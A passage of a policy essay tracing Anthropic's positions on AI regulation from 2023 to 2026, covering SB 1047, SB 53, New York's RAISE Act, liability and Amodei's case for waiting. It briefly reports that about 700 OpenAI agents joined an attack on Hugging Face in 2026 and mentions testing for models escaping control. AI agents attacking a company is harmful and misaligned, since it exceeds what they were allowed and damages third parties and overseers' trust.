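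Anthropic had already raised this worry in June 2023, when it urged policymakers not to define "static standards". Amodei told Blumenthal at the hearing that tests would need to change as people learned which of them worked, and he compared the situation to the first years of flight, when people knew little about what made airplanes crash. He wanted a regulatory system that would take in new knowledge almost automatically, though he admitted that he did not know the best way to build one. The company thus treated the speed of change as a reason to create a regulator that could update its tests in 2023, and as a reason to delay standards in 2025.

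Disclosure came first in the plan of June 2023, and the 2025 proposal described it as an interim step while industry and government worked on standards. Anthropic was arguably still following the same sequence, but Amodei had attached dates to it in 2023, and the earliest of them had arrived by the middle of 2025.

### Were the risks too unclear for rules?

Amodei wrote in his June 2026 essay that in 2023 and 2024 neither the form of the risks nor the way to test for them was clear enough for good rules, so Anthropic concluded that "the right approach at that time was transparency".

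What he told senators in 2023 supports part of this. He repeatedly raised the difficulty of testing at the hearing and asked for money to solve it, so it is not an excuse he invented afterwards. His claim about the form of the risks is weaker, because in 2023 he described who would gain the ability to do harm, which steps AI would help them with and roughly when. He also listed what the tests should cover, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and a system's ability to escape control. Those are three of the four areas in the June 2026 proposal, which adds only the automation of AI research. He made the same comparison with cars and airplanes in 2023, too.

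Amodei's June essay is incomplete as a history of what Anthropic asked for. The company had settled on transparency by 2025, but in his July 2023 testimony Amodei, its chief executive, asked Congress for tests that models must pass. He does not mention this in the essay, though he has not tried to hide it. In September 2026 he linked to the testimony as an example of the well-considered regulation that Anthropic had advocated.

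The best defence is that Anthropic endorsed a principle, which someone can do while opposing a particular bill. The testimony set no pass mark or penalty, and did not say who could refuse a release or how large a model had to be before the rules applied. What Anthropic learned after the hearing is a weaker defence. It adopted its responsible scaling policy in September 2023, and Amodei later complained of the effort wasted on fixed requirements. But in October 2024, after a year under the policy, the company was "fundamentally convinced" that such policies were workable and offered them as a prototype for regulation.

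The critics can reply that a government does not need finished tests to create a testing regime. Congress could have given an agency the authority to require tests, the money to develop them and the freedom to revise them, which is roughly what Amodei described in 2023. An agency with poor tests might still act as a rubber stamp and wrongly reassure the public about a model. Amodei knew that in 2023 and asked for the regime anyway. Testing had also improved since then. By October 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute had tested models from several companies, including Anthropic, for expert knowledge of biology and chemistry.

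Anthropic's limited knowledge of testing can explain why it did not give Congress a detailed bill in 2023. That is a weaker explanation for why the company later stopped asking for mandatory testing, since it knew more about testing by then. Its October 2024 essay suggests a more political reason. Anthropic wrote that California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed a month earlier, had failed to win over "a critical mass of stakeholders", and it used the same phrase for the support its own preferred law would need.

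## California's SB 1047 in 2024: liability, and penalties before harm

The Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047, failed to win over that critical mass. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, which would have been the country's first AI safety law, according to the local news site Mission Local. Anthropic had endorsed principles in 2023, but now it had a full legal text to consider. It had to decide which duties a government should be able to enforce, and whether the government could enforce them before anyone was hurt.

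### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model commits with little human supervision.

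Before training such a model, the bill required a developer to protect it against theft and be able to promptly shut down the training and every copy the developer controlled. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out its tests, its safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown. The public would see a redacted version, and the attorney general could read the whole protocol. From January 2026, the developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year. The bill also required incident reports to the attorney general and protected whistleblowers.

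The bill's strictest duty barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Unlike SB 53, the bill set a safety standard, so a company could have broken the law even if it faithfully followed a lax plan.

Earlier versions of the bill went further. They created a state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to review annual certifications from developers, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Developers had to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause a catastrophe, and the attorney general could sue for large penalties before any harm occurred, for example if a company failed to test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons.

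### The trade Anthropic proposed

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support SB 1047 but would if the legislature amended it. The company saw a "strong likelihood" that AI systems would become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and it did not think private companies had adequate incentives to prevent such harm. It accepted what it called the bill's "safety core," the idea that every frontier developer should have a plan, be honest about it and have a reason to make it work.

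Anthropic wanted to replace most of SB 1047's pre-harm enforcement with deterrence. Under its proposal, the state would require companies to write and publish a safety plan but would have no say in the plan's contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to produce or follow a plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

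If terrorists used a model to make a pathogen, their victims might struggle to win a case against the developer, because someone else chose to kill. Under Anthropic's proposal, the victims could point out that other developers had tested whether their models would give this kind of help and that this one had not. If that failure materially contributed to the attack, the developer would share the liability. Anthropic argued that courts would be right not to blame a laptop manufacturer for an attack planned on its machine, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it. But a developer can train an AI system to refuse, so Anthropic thought developers owed the public a duty to try.

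The letter contained many smaller requests, and the legislature accepted about half of the substantial ones. Wiener amended the bill on August 15, and Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the result.

| Anthropic's request | The bill after amendment |
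|---|---|
| Confine pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risk | Fines on developers only for harm or imminent risk, but court orders still available before harm |
| Make the plan's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Accepted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Accepted, but its main duties moved to another state agency |
| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | Accepted |
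| Remove a rule requiring uniform prices for computing and models | Accepted |
| Remove identity checks on large customers of cloud providers | Refused |
| Protect whistleblowers only over false statements and breaches of the plan, and exempt contractors | Lighter duties for contractors, but broad protection remained |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Refused |
| Treat a modified model as new only if the changes cost at least $10 million, or 10% of the original cost if that is more | A $10 million threshold |
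| Require secure storage of a dangerous model's weights in place of deletion | Explicit mention of deletion removed |
| Exempt military and intelligence uses and remove an open-ended category of critical harm | Refused |

Wiener also lowered the developers' duty from reasonable assurance to reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases. In a statement reported in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), he said that the changes met the industry's core concerns but gave no group everything it asked for.

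The amended bill was milder than Anthropic's proposal on one point. Anthropic would have let the state punish a developer for lying about its plan even if no one was harmed. According to Calvin, the amended bill allowed fines on developers only if there was harm or an imminent risk. The attorney general could still ask a court to order a developer to comply, but such an order deters lying less than a fine does.

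### The August letter

By then the bill allowed much narrower enforcement before harm, but it still banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models and required annual audits. In a second letter, which Amodei signed on August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and the company's own version. The company now believed that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this". It also thought companies of its kind could manage the burden of compliance.

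Anthropic still worried about the state's remaining powers to act before any harm occurred. A state agency would write binding rules for auditors, who would have to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and the company feared that vague audits would not stay focused on safety. It also said the attorney general's power to seek court orders before harm could be a "vector for overreach".

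Amodei has since described the letter as cautious support, which is accurate, though it was more cautious than supportive. He gave Newsom the pros and cons to inform his decision but did not ask him to sign. Supporters of the bill described Anthropic's position more generously. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on anonymous sources in the campaign for the bill, reported that Anthropic had "dithered" over an earlier version but came out in support in the end.

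Like the company's October essay, the letter warned that disclosure alone would not stop developers from adopting weak plans. Anthropic also wanted "harder incentives" and suggested stronger liability for catastrophes, private regulators with a reason to prevent them, or insurance rules.

### Whether lawsuits can prevent a catastrophe

Anthropic's version relied mostly on the threat of a lawsuit. Critics of that approach first object that a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, which is one of Shavell's four factors.

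Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.9%. The safeguard is worth $1 billion to society, which is 0.1% of $1 trillion. But a developer worth $20 billion can lose only $20 billion, so the safeguard is worth only $20 million to its shareholders. If lawsuits were their only concern, they would not pay for it. The developer would have to be worth at least $100 billion for the threat of liability to justify the expense. That threat would give no incentive to prevent a disaster that also destroyed the courts.

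Owners and staff have other reasons to be careful, including wanting to stay alive, but they would have those reasons without any law. Compulsory insurance would put more money at stake and give an insurer a reason to inspect the developer. This would help with a disaster costing tens of billions of dollars, but much less with one costing a trillion.

Another weakness is that the threat of liability depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. Anthropic presented this as an advantage, writing that honest sceptics could support its version of the bill because they would be free not to guard against dangers they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". But they would also be putting other people at risk. A developer that thought the safeguard in the example reduced the risk by only 0.001% would value it at $200,000. Liability therefore has the least effect on developers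 who think the danger is imaginary, and they are the most likely to be careless.

Liability also does little about near misses. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on the company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Mission Local reported, but they caused little damage to sue for. Under Anthropic's July 2024 proposal, California could have acted against OpenAI only if it had broken or misrepresented its own plan or created an imminent catastrophic risk. State officials said the incident did not even meet the threshold for a report under SB 53.

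Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident, and the bill's text gives him a decent case. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested, and a critical failure of the controls around a model. But an incident also had to "demonstrably" raise the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that this one did.

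The bill's audits might have mattered more, because they would have been required since January 2026 and the attorney general could have asked to see the full reports. In the actual investigation, OpenAI decided what outsiders could examine. Mission Local reported that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, though it had noticed irregularities in May, and that the outsiders agreed not to study whether the company's safeguards had worked.

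### The case against early rules

Anthropic's main argument in 2024 was that nobody yet knew what good rules would be. Its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months writing its responsible scaling policy, and applying it to a single product launch had exposed many ambiguities. The company argued that an agency that had never built a frontier model would know less, and saw a substantial risk that the state "will simply be wrong about what is actually effective". It called its policies "wet clay" and warned that rules written too early might lock the industry into bad practice.

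Liability avoids this problem because a court looks at the harm that happened and asks what would have prevented it, so nobody has to predict which test will matter. A developer that discovers a better safeguard has a reason to use it without waiting for a regulator to change the rules. Liability also affects companies as soon as the law is in force, since they respond to the prospect of a lawsuit.

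This is a strong argument against the Frontier Model Division, which would have issued guidance in a field without settled methods. It is much weaker against the bill that reached Newsom. That version no longer created the agency, and Mowshowitz pointed out in *Guide to SB 1047* that the state's remaining guidance on safety plans was not mandatory. The bill still required reasonable care, the standard that Anthropic wanted courts to apply after a catastrophe. A judge who can compare a company's plan with best practice after thousands of deaths can make much the same comparison beforehand.

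A judge ruling before any harm had occurred would have less evidence and might issue an order blocking a harmless model. California law limits that risk because, as Calvin noted, courts grant such orders only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Anthropic had accepted that the state could step in early against an imminent catastrophe, so the disagreement was over how certain the danger had to be.

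Anthropic's dates make the delay harder to defend. In August 2024 Amodei warned of serious misuse in "as little as 1-3 years", so perhaps from August 2025. He thought detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, or from August 2026 at the earliest. By his estimates, the danger could arrive a year before the rules, and liability was supposed to cover that gap. Anthropic could reasonably prefer liability as a temporary measure, but that argument depended on California passing it.

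### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, as Senator Scott Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and the Senate then passed it 29 to 9. Astral Codex Ten reported that Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous.

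Hardly anyone had asked for the bill to reach small developers. Astral Codex Ten noted that opponents had demanded guarantees that it would not, and that supporters had gladly given them. Senator Scott Wiener said in a statement that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

Newsom's stated reason for vetoing the bill had nothing to do with pre-harm enforcement, the feature that Anthropic had worked hardest to remove. If he meant what he wrote, Anthropic's amendments could not have saved the bill. The bill's supporters believed he was protecting friends and donors in the technology industry. In that case, the bill's fate depended on whether those people would drop their opposition, and they did not.

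### Amodei's account in December 2026

Amodei gave his own history of the bill in December 2026, in a long reply to a critic on X. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) published a full translation in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). Amodei called SB 1047 a formative experience. He wrote that Anthropic concluded early that all the large AI companies loathed the bill, and that Newsom would almost certainly veto it unless at least one of them was neutral or supportive. Anthropic, which then had about 500 employees, did not count as large.

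He therefore looked for a compromise. For several weeks, he wrote, he spent many hours a day rereading the bill, talking to other companies about their objections and studying how laws had worked in other industries. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its author and wrote most of the amendment letter. Anthropic then tried to soften the industry's opposition and, in his view, nearly succeeded. But the other companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict, and Anthropic would not give up more. After sending the August letter, he called Newsom to repeat its message.

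Evidence from the time supports most of Amodei's account. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After the veto, Calvin said supporters had been up against an industry "not used to substantive regulations". The news report that quoted him, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), called the veto one of the governor's "least surprising moves of the year". The July letter proposes a new structure for the bill, as Amodei describes. His own word is the main evidence for the telephone call and the private negotiations.

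Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, supported the bill, which is an exception to Amodei's claim that every large company hated it, though he may not have regarded xAI as large. If xAI does count as large, Newsom vetoed the bill despite a large company's support, so neutrality from one such company would not have been enough to prevent the veto.

It is also unclear whether compromise was working. On August 19, after the amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the speaker of the Assembly, acknowledging the improvements but saying that "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill" remained. Anthropic's proposals had weakened the bill without winning over any of the big opponents. They did lead to Anthropic's own qualified support, and Astral Codex Ten thought the split among the companies was useful because it undercut the claim that the bill was a plot by big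 AI companies to shut out competitors.

Amodei has good evidence that the original bill had little chance, since even the milder version failed. He has less evidence that his approach was better. The best support is that Newsom signed SB 53 the next year, after Wiener had left out the liability clauses, compulsory audits and shutdown requirement. This shows that Newsom would sign a weaker bill, but not that he would have signed Anthropic's version of SB 1047, which still held developers liable for catastrophes.

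### Did the bill create its own enemies?

Amodei's most serious accusation in his reply is against the AI safety movement. His impression is that its supporters pushed too strong a bill and made it a factional fight on social media, which helped build a lasting coalition against regulation that shaped the politics of 2025 and 2026. He had already made part of this criticism in August 2024, when he told Newsom that the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its backers had neglected its side effects until very late.

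The coalition meant to last. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain and a leading opponent, celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a letter that opened with "We won!", and warned that the fight to protect open-source AI was not over. But his main complaint was that the bill regulated the technology when it should have regulated its applications. The same complaint would have applied to Anthropic's version, which also placed duties on the developers of large models.

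Also in 2024, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed a California bill to restrict discrimination by AI in areas such as housing and employment, which would have regulated applications of AI. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against that bill too, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*, and it failed that year. OpenAI had hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring. This suggests that the industry would have organised against state AI laws even if Wiener had written a gentler bill.

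Wiener called the bill a "light touch" measure, and after the veto some supporters warned that the next one would be harsher. The policy writer Dean Ball, a critic of the bill whom Amodei read for well-informed objections, urged supporters to split it up and pursue audits, whistleblower protection or transparency separately. SB 53 came closer to what Ball advised than to the harsher bill supporters had warned of.

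As of 2026, Wiener thinks he was right. He told Mission Local in September that people had called him and his allies "doomers" and had dismissed the risks as science fiction. He is not a disinterested witness, because his successful campaign for Congress received more than $3 million from Public First Action, a group that Anthropic funds heavily, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). He says the money reflects only his record on AI. It would give him a motive to go easy on Anthropic, but not to defend the bill that the company had wanted to cut down.

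Calvin, who has no such motive, also regrets the veto. He told Mission Local that under SB 1047 the state could have begun to set up mandatory audits and require companies to take more precautions against loss of control. He objects to the lost time, which a former OpenAI employee put at roughly two years.

### Liability after the veto

In 2024 Anthropic wanted both published plans and liability, and it leaned more toward liability than its 2025 campaigns for transparency might suggest. In its July letter, it called shared liability for catastrophes "the core of the proposal". It opposed penalties imposed before any harm had occurred and proposed liability instead.

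Anthropic's preference for transparency came afterwards. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 dropped the liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic endorsed the bill. The company could support a weaker law as a first step without having changed its mind, but SB 53 contained neither the pre-harm enforcement Anthropic had argued against nor the liability it had offered in exchange.

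Amodei returned to liability in November 2026, in the second of his essays on pacing. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that AI regulation should not replace or weaken existing tort law, the law under which injured people sue. He said companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, in proportion to their fault. "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability," he added. He also wrote that liability is not enough by itself, and asked for regulation as well. Mowshowitz agreed because he considers liability vital but thinks the incentives "do not line up".

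Amodei now accepts the main point made by critics of the 2024 trade, though he predicted in the August letter that stricter rules would make sense within two or three years, and November 2026 falls inside that period. He asks for less on liability than in 2024, when Anthropic wanted a new clause to make it easier to hold a developer responsible if someone else used its model to kill. In 2026 he asked lawmakers to leave existing law alone, so victims would still have to persuade a court that the developer owed them a duty. His position also excludes strict liability, under which a developer would pay for a catastrophe however careful it had been. But it commits him to opposing any bill that offers developers immunity in return for publishing a safety plan.

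## Transparency laws in 2025 and the argument for waiting

The charge against Anthropic fits the year after the veto better than any other. That year, its leaders told audiences that powerful AI might be two or three years away while asking lawmakers for little more than disclosure.

Amodei's most prominent intervention that summer was against a provision in the large policy bill that President Trump wanted from Congress. The provision was meant to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years. In a New York Times article in June 2025, Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument". Without a federal plan, he wrote in a passage that Quartz quotes, it would bring "the worst of both worlds", because the states could not act and there would be no national policy. He argued that AI was advancing too quickly for a ten-year ban. Fortune (2025) quotes his belief that AI systems "could change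 the world, fundamentally, within two years", while in ten years "all bets are off". He wanted Congress and the White House to create a national transparency standard instead.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban at the start of July, but in December Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to sue states over their AI laws. The order also threatens to withhold high-speed internet funding from states that do not comply, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

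### Anthropic's framework of July 2025

Within days of the Senate vote, Anthropic published its proposed standard as a model for federal, state or international rules. The standard would apply only to the largest developers, and Anthropic suggested a possible cut-off of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in annual research or capital spending.

Each of these developers would write a "Secure Development Framework" explaining how it assessed and reduced unreasonable risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm and harm from misaligned models acting on their own. The developer would publish the framework, with sensitive parts redacted, and certify that it was complying. With every new model it would also publish a system card summarizing its tests, their results and the safeguards. Lying about compliance would become illegal, so existing whistleblower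 laws would protect employees who exposed the lie.

This was less than Anthropic had asked for in October 2024, when it also wanted some pressure on developers to write good plans. The July framework relies on publicity for that pressure. Lying is the only offence it includes, so a developer that broke its own plan and admitted it would apparently face no penalty. The framework also doesn't require developers to report accidents.

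Anthropic considered rigid government standards "especially counterproductive" at that stage, and thought that industry, government and academics might need "months to years" to agree on proper ones. A month earlier, Amodei had warned that the world could change fundamentally within two years. If agreeing on standards took years, they would arrive after the systems they were meant for.

### What SB 53 lost on the way

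California was further along. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had asked a group of academics and industry experts how the state should govern frontier AI. In June 2025 the group recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which Wiener worked into SB 53. Wiener dropped the idea of making developers pay for catastrophes. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that he ended one of his messages announcing the new version with "No liability".

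A July analysis for the California State Assembly describes annual outside audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The audits would not have begun until 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. That was later than any date in Amodei's early 2025 forecast of two to four years.

Legislators removed the audits anyway, along with much else, in the last weeks before the vote. The San Francisco Public Press traced most of the changes, and a second California State Assembly analysis records the change concerning models used internally.

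| Provision | Earlier draft | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum fine for a catastrophe | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable if it could create a safety risk | Reportable only after injury or death |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, officers and board members | Employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents |
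| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state's emergency office |
| Deaths or injuries that count as a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |

The last change made the law slightly broader, and all the others made it weaker. Companies may also black out trade secrets in their published plans. State officials have no right to read the missing parts, although SB 1047 would have given the attorney general that right.

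Nobody has admitted asking for the cuts. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall many of the details, and his staff said they were unable to answer its questions about who was behind the edits. A spokesman said that Anthropic had given "technical assistance" and that Wiener had talked with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. When the newspaper asked for legislative records, the Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener's office.

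In his December 2026 reply on X, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had wanted a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. The public evidence only loosely supports this. Anthropic's September 2025 endorsement suggested three improvements: a better way of deciding which models to cover than computing power alone, more detail from developers about their tests, and authority for regulators to update the rules as the technology changes. The last would have mattered a good deal. But the company did not ask for the audits or the larger fines to be restored. It must have known that the bill no longer included them, because its summary described the internal risk assessments as confidential. It also praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

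KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat any company that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state law, and Meta set up a political fund to fight regulation. The Assembly passed the bill by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor, and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

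### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill in June, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, by Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025) explains that the bill required large developers to publish safety plans, as SB 53 does, and also barred them from releasing models that posed a catastrophic risk, such as mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The ban on release was a safety standard, which neither SB 53 nor Anthropic's framework contained.

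While the bill waited for the governor's signature, Jack Clark criticised it on social media. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that he had "some concerns", alongside a trade association's call for a veto. He thought key definitions were too broad for companies to know how to comply, and that a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents would produce a flood of unimportant reports. He also objected that developers might get no chance to fix a faulty plan before the state acted, and that fines of millions of dollars for technical breaches were "a real risk to smaller companies". He wrote that state bills should be "narrowly focused on transparency and not overly prescriptive", and that ideally the country would have a single rule.

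Bores replied that the thread was misleading. The bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on computing for their final training runs, so small companies were exempt, and courts usually keep the largest fines for severe violations. Financial firms already report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and a short first notice would be enough. He argued that a right to correct mistakes before any enforcement would make the law ineffective, and added that Anthropic's usual urgency about public safety seemed "surprisingly absent".

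Bores was plainly right about small companies, and Clark should have known it, since Anthropic's framework a month later used a threshold of similar size. Clark's complaint about vague definitions is normal for a company that would have to comply, and some of it may have been fair. But he did not say that Anthropic would support the bill if the legislature fixed these points, as the company had said of SB 1047.

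The bill then changed in the direction Clark wanted. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text with the wording of California's SB 53, and that the sponsors won back a few stronger measures. The bill lost its bar on releasing dangerous models. OpenAI had lobbied Hochul for the California wording, as had Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, writes that the result "harmonizes directly with existing rules".

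Anthropic supported the law in that form. Amodei has since listed RAISE in both of his 2026 policy essays as one of the transparency laws that the company supported and helped to pass. This is accurate for the law Hochul signed, but he does not mention the stronger bill that his co-founder had criticised.

### The argument for waiting

Amodei explained the reasoning behind these choices in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, when that reasoning still guided the company. He restated it in June, in the essay where he moved on to stricter demands. He started from the view that nobody in 2023 and 2024 could describe the danger precisely enough to write a good rule against it.

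He borrows two ideas to explain why this matters. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, so regulation tends to be both burdensome and ineffective. The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to control them easily. A legislature that writes detailed rules early will therefore probably guard against the wrong things, and laws are much harder to correct than voluntary policies.

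Disclosure laws are supposed to show scientists and officials which dangers are growing, by requiring developers to publish their tests and report their accidents. Lawmakers can then write rules for those dangers without burdening everything else. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, called disclosure rules "evidence-generating policy". Amodei wrote in January that the most constructive course for the moment was to ask for "limited rules while we learn" whether the evidence justified anything stricter. He added that an honest search for evidence might show that the danger was small, but that if "truly strong evidence" of risk emerged, the rules should be proportionately strong.

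Amodei also feared a backlash. He thought the most extreme voices of 2023 and 2024 had already provoked one, and that useless tests, which he called "safety theater", would make safety laws in general look silly. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, welcomed this part of the essay. *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) contrasts Amodei's caution with state legislators who rush to require things like hourly pop-up warnings with no idea whether they work. Frazier wants AI laws to expire unless someone shows that they help, though he also advises some scepticism about Amodei, who has money at stake. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought the essay good in many respects but, unlike Frazier, wanted stronger calls to action.

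Neither of Amodei's borrowed ideas supports waiting as firmly as he suggests. Hayek was writing about knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, which no official could collect, whereas a few companies hold the knowledge about frontier models. The San Francisco Public Press counted five companies covered by SB 53, and a state can order them to hand over what they know. The harder problem is that nobody, inside the companies or outside, has fully reliable tests, and only research will fix that.

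The Collingridge dilemma is that lawmakers do not know what to regulate early in a technology's development, and by the time they do, the technology is so entrenched that they struggle to change it. Amodei uses the dilemma mainly to explain why early rules would have failed. Someone who expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a couple of years ought to worry at least as much about regulating too late.

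### Clark and the policies nobody would regret

Clark had come to a similar policy through different reasoning. In a June 2024 essay he looked back at 2019, when he worked at OpenAI and the company at first refused to release its language model GPT-2 in full for fear of misuse. Willison (2024), recommending the essay in *GPT-2 five years later*, noted that anyone could by then train a model of that class for about $20. Clark compared predicting AI to trading in financial markets, where an investor can be right about what will happen and still be badly wrong about when. He concluded that in policy "a little goes a long way" and that it was better to push a few ideas that would be good in all possible futures than to bet on one future. He also warned that governments rarely give back powers.

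In March 2025 Clark began to doubt whether this was enough. In *Import AI 405*, an issue of his newsletter, he wrote that he expected powerful AI soon, "likely during this Presidential Administration", which ends in January 2029 (Clark, 2025). So far he had argued only for "no regret" measures, which would be useful whether powerful AI came in 2027 or in 2040. These included better testing organisations, monitoring of the economy, more chip factories and power stations, and stronger security at AI companies. He thought they would almost certainly not be sufficient if powerful AI came at the end of 2026 or in 2027.

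He then listed measures that someone who believed in short timelines might want and might later regret. One was a legal requirement for outsiders to test models before release, which Amodei had asked the Senate for in 2023. Clark now called it "extremely costly", because it would slow development and could provoke a reaction like the one to SB 1047. Extreme security at the companies might also backfire if staff came to resent it. Dramatic public warnings could lead officials to ignore later ones if the danger did not appear when predicted. He took no position, and wrote that the questions had no obvious answers.

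This newsletter is important evidence for the charge, which requires Anthropic's leaders to have believed that their own requests were too weak. Clark came close to saying so publicly fifteen months before Amodei wrote that the company's earlier requests were "not enough". His view was conditional on powerful AI arriving by the end of 2027, and he wrote that he was increasingly worried it might.

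His rule about regret has a weakness that a little arithmetic brings out. A policy that must be good in every future gives the least likely future a veto. Suppose Clark's "likely" means a 60% chance that powerful AI arrives by January 2029, and a testing mandate would do 10 units of good if it did. If powerful AI came later, the mandate would do *d* units of harm through delay and resentment. Its expected value is

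0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × *d*

which stays positive until *d* reaches 15. To reject the mandate on these grounds, Clark would have to think that an unnecessary one does at least one and a half times as much harm as a necessary one does good. Friction and a political backlash are real costs, but they are small beside a catastrophe.

His better objection is political. If a demand for mandatory testing only produces another failed bill, it does no good in either future and still causes a backlash. This objection rests on a judgment about what could pass rather than on regret.

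### Was there time to wait?

The plan was to require disclosure, learn from it, and then write precise rules. SB 53 took effect fifteen months after the veto of SB 1047, even though it was a mild law with a determined sponsor and an expert report behind it. If lawmakers had spent 2026 studying the first year of disclosures, and the next law had then taken another fifteen months, strict rules would have begun in about April 2028. Amodei's forecast in early 2025 implied that powerful AI would arrive between early 2027 and early 2029, and his latest one implies mid-2027 to mid-2028. By his forecasts, strict rules would have begun somewhere between about nine months before powerful AI arrived and fifteen months after.

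Lawmakers can move faster once a danger is obvious, so the second law may take less than fifteen months. But the plan also assumes that evidence comes before the damage does. This was true of hacking, because Anthropic found that Mythos could break into software before releasing the model widely and had time to restrict access. With biology, the first clear evidence may be an epidemic, and a plan that waits for evidence would then work badly. Amodei wrote in January that the motive for a massive biological attack "only has to materialize once", and that a pathogen can spread faster than people can organise vaccines and treatment.

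Anthropic already had evidence of risk in biology. According to the January essay, the company's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might be doubling or tripling a person's chance of success in several areas relevant to making a biological weapon. Anthropic responded with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous answers, which made up nearly 5% of the cost of running some models. Amodei pointed out that not every rival had them and that no law required companies to keep them. He worried about a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company has a reason to save money by dropping its classifiers even though everyone would be safer if all kept them.

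By his own account, Amodei had a specific danger, a countermeasure that worked fairly well, an estimate of its cost and a reason why companies would not keep paying for it voluntarily. That seems enough to write a precise law, such as one requiring every frontier developer to run such a classifier and prove that it worked against determined attackers. But Amodei wrote only that the time for targeted legislation on biological weapons "may be approaching soon", and that lawmakers should start with transparency. In July 2025, soon after those measurements, Anthropic had warned against rigid government standards. In January, Amodei did support one binding rule for a different industry, which would require companies that make DNA to order to screen what customers ask for. An MIT study had found that 36 of 38 such companies would supply the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

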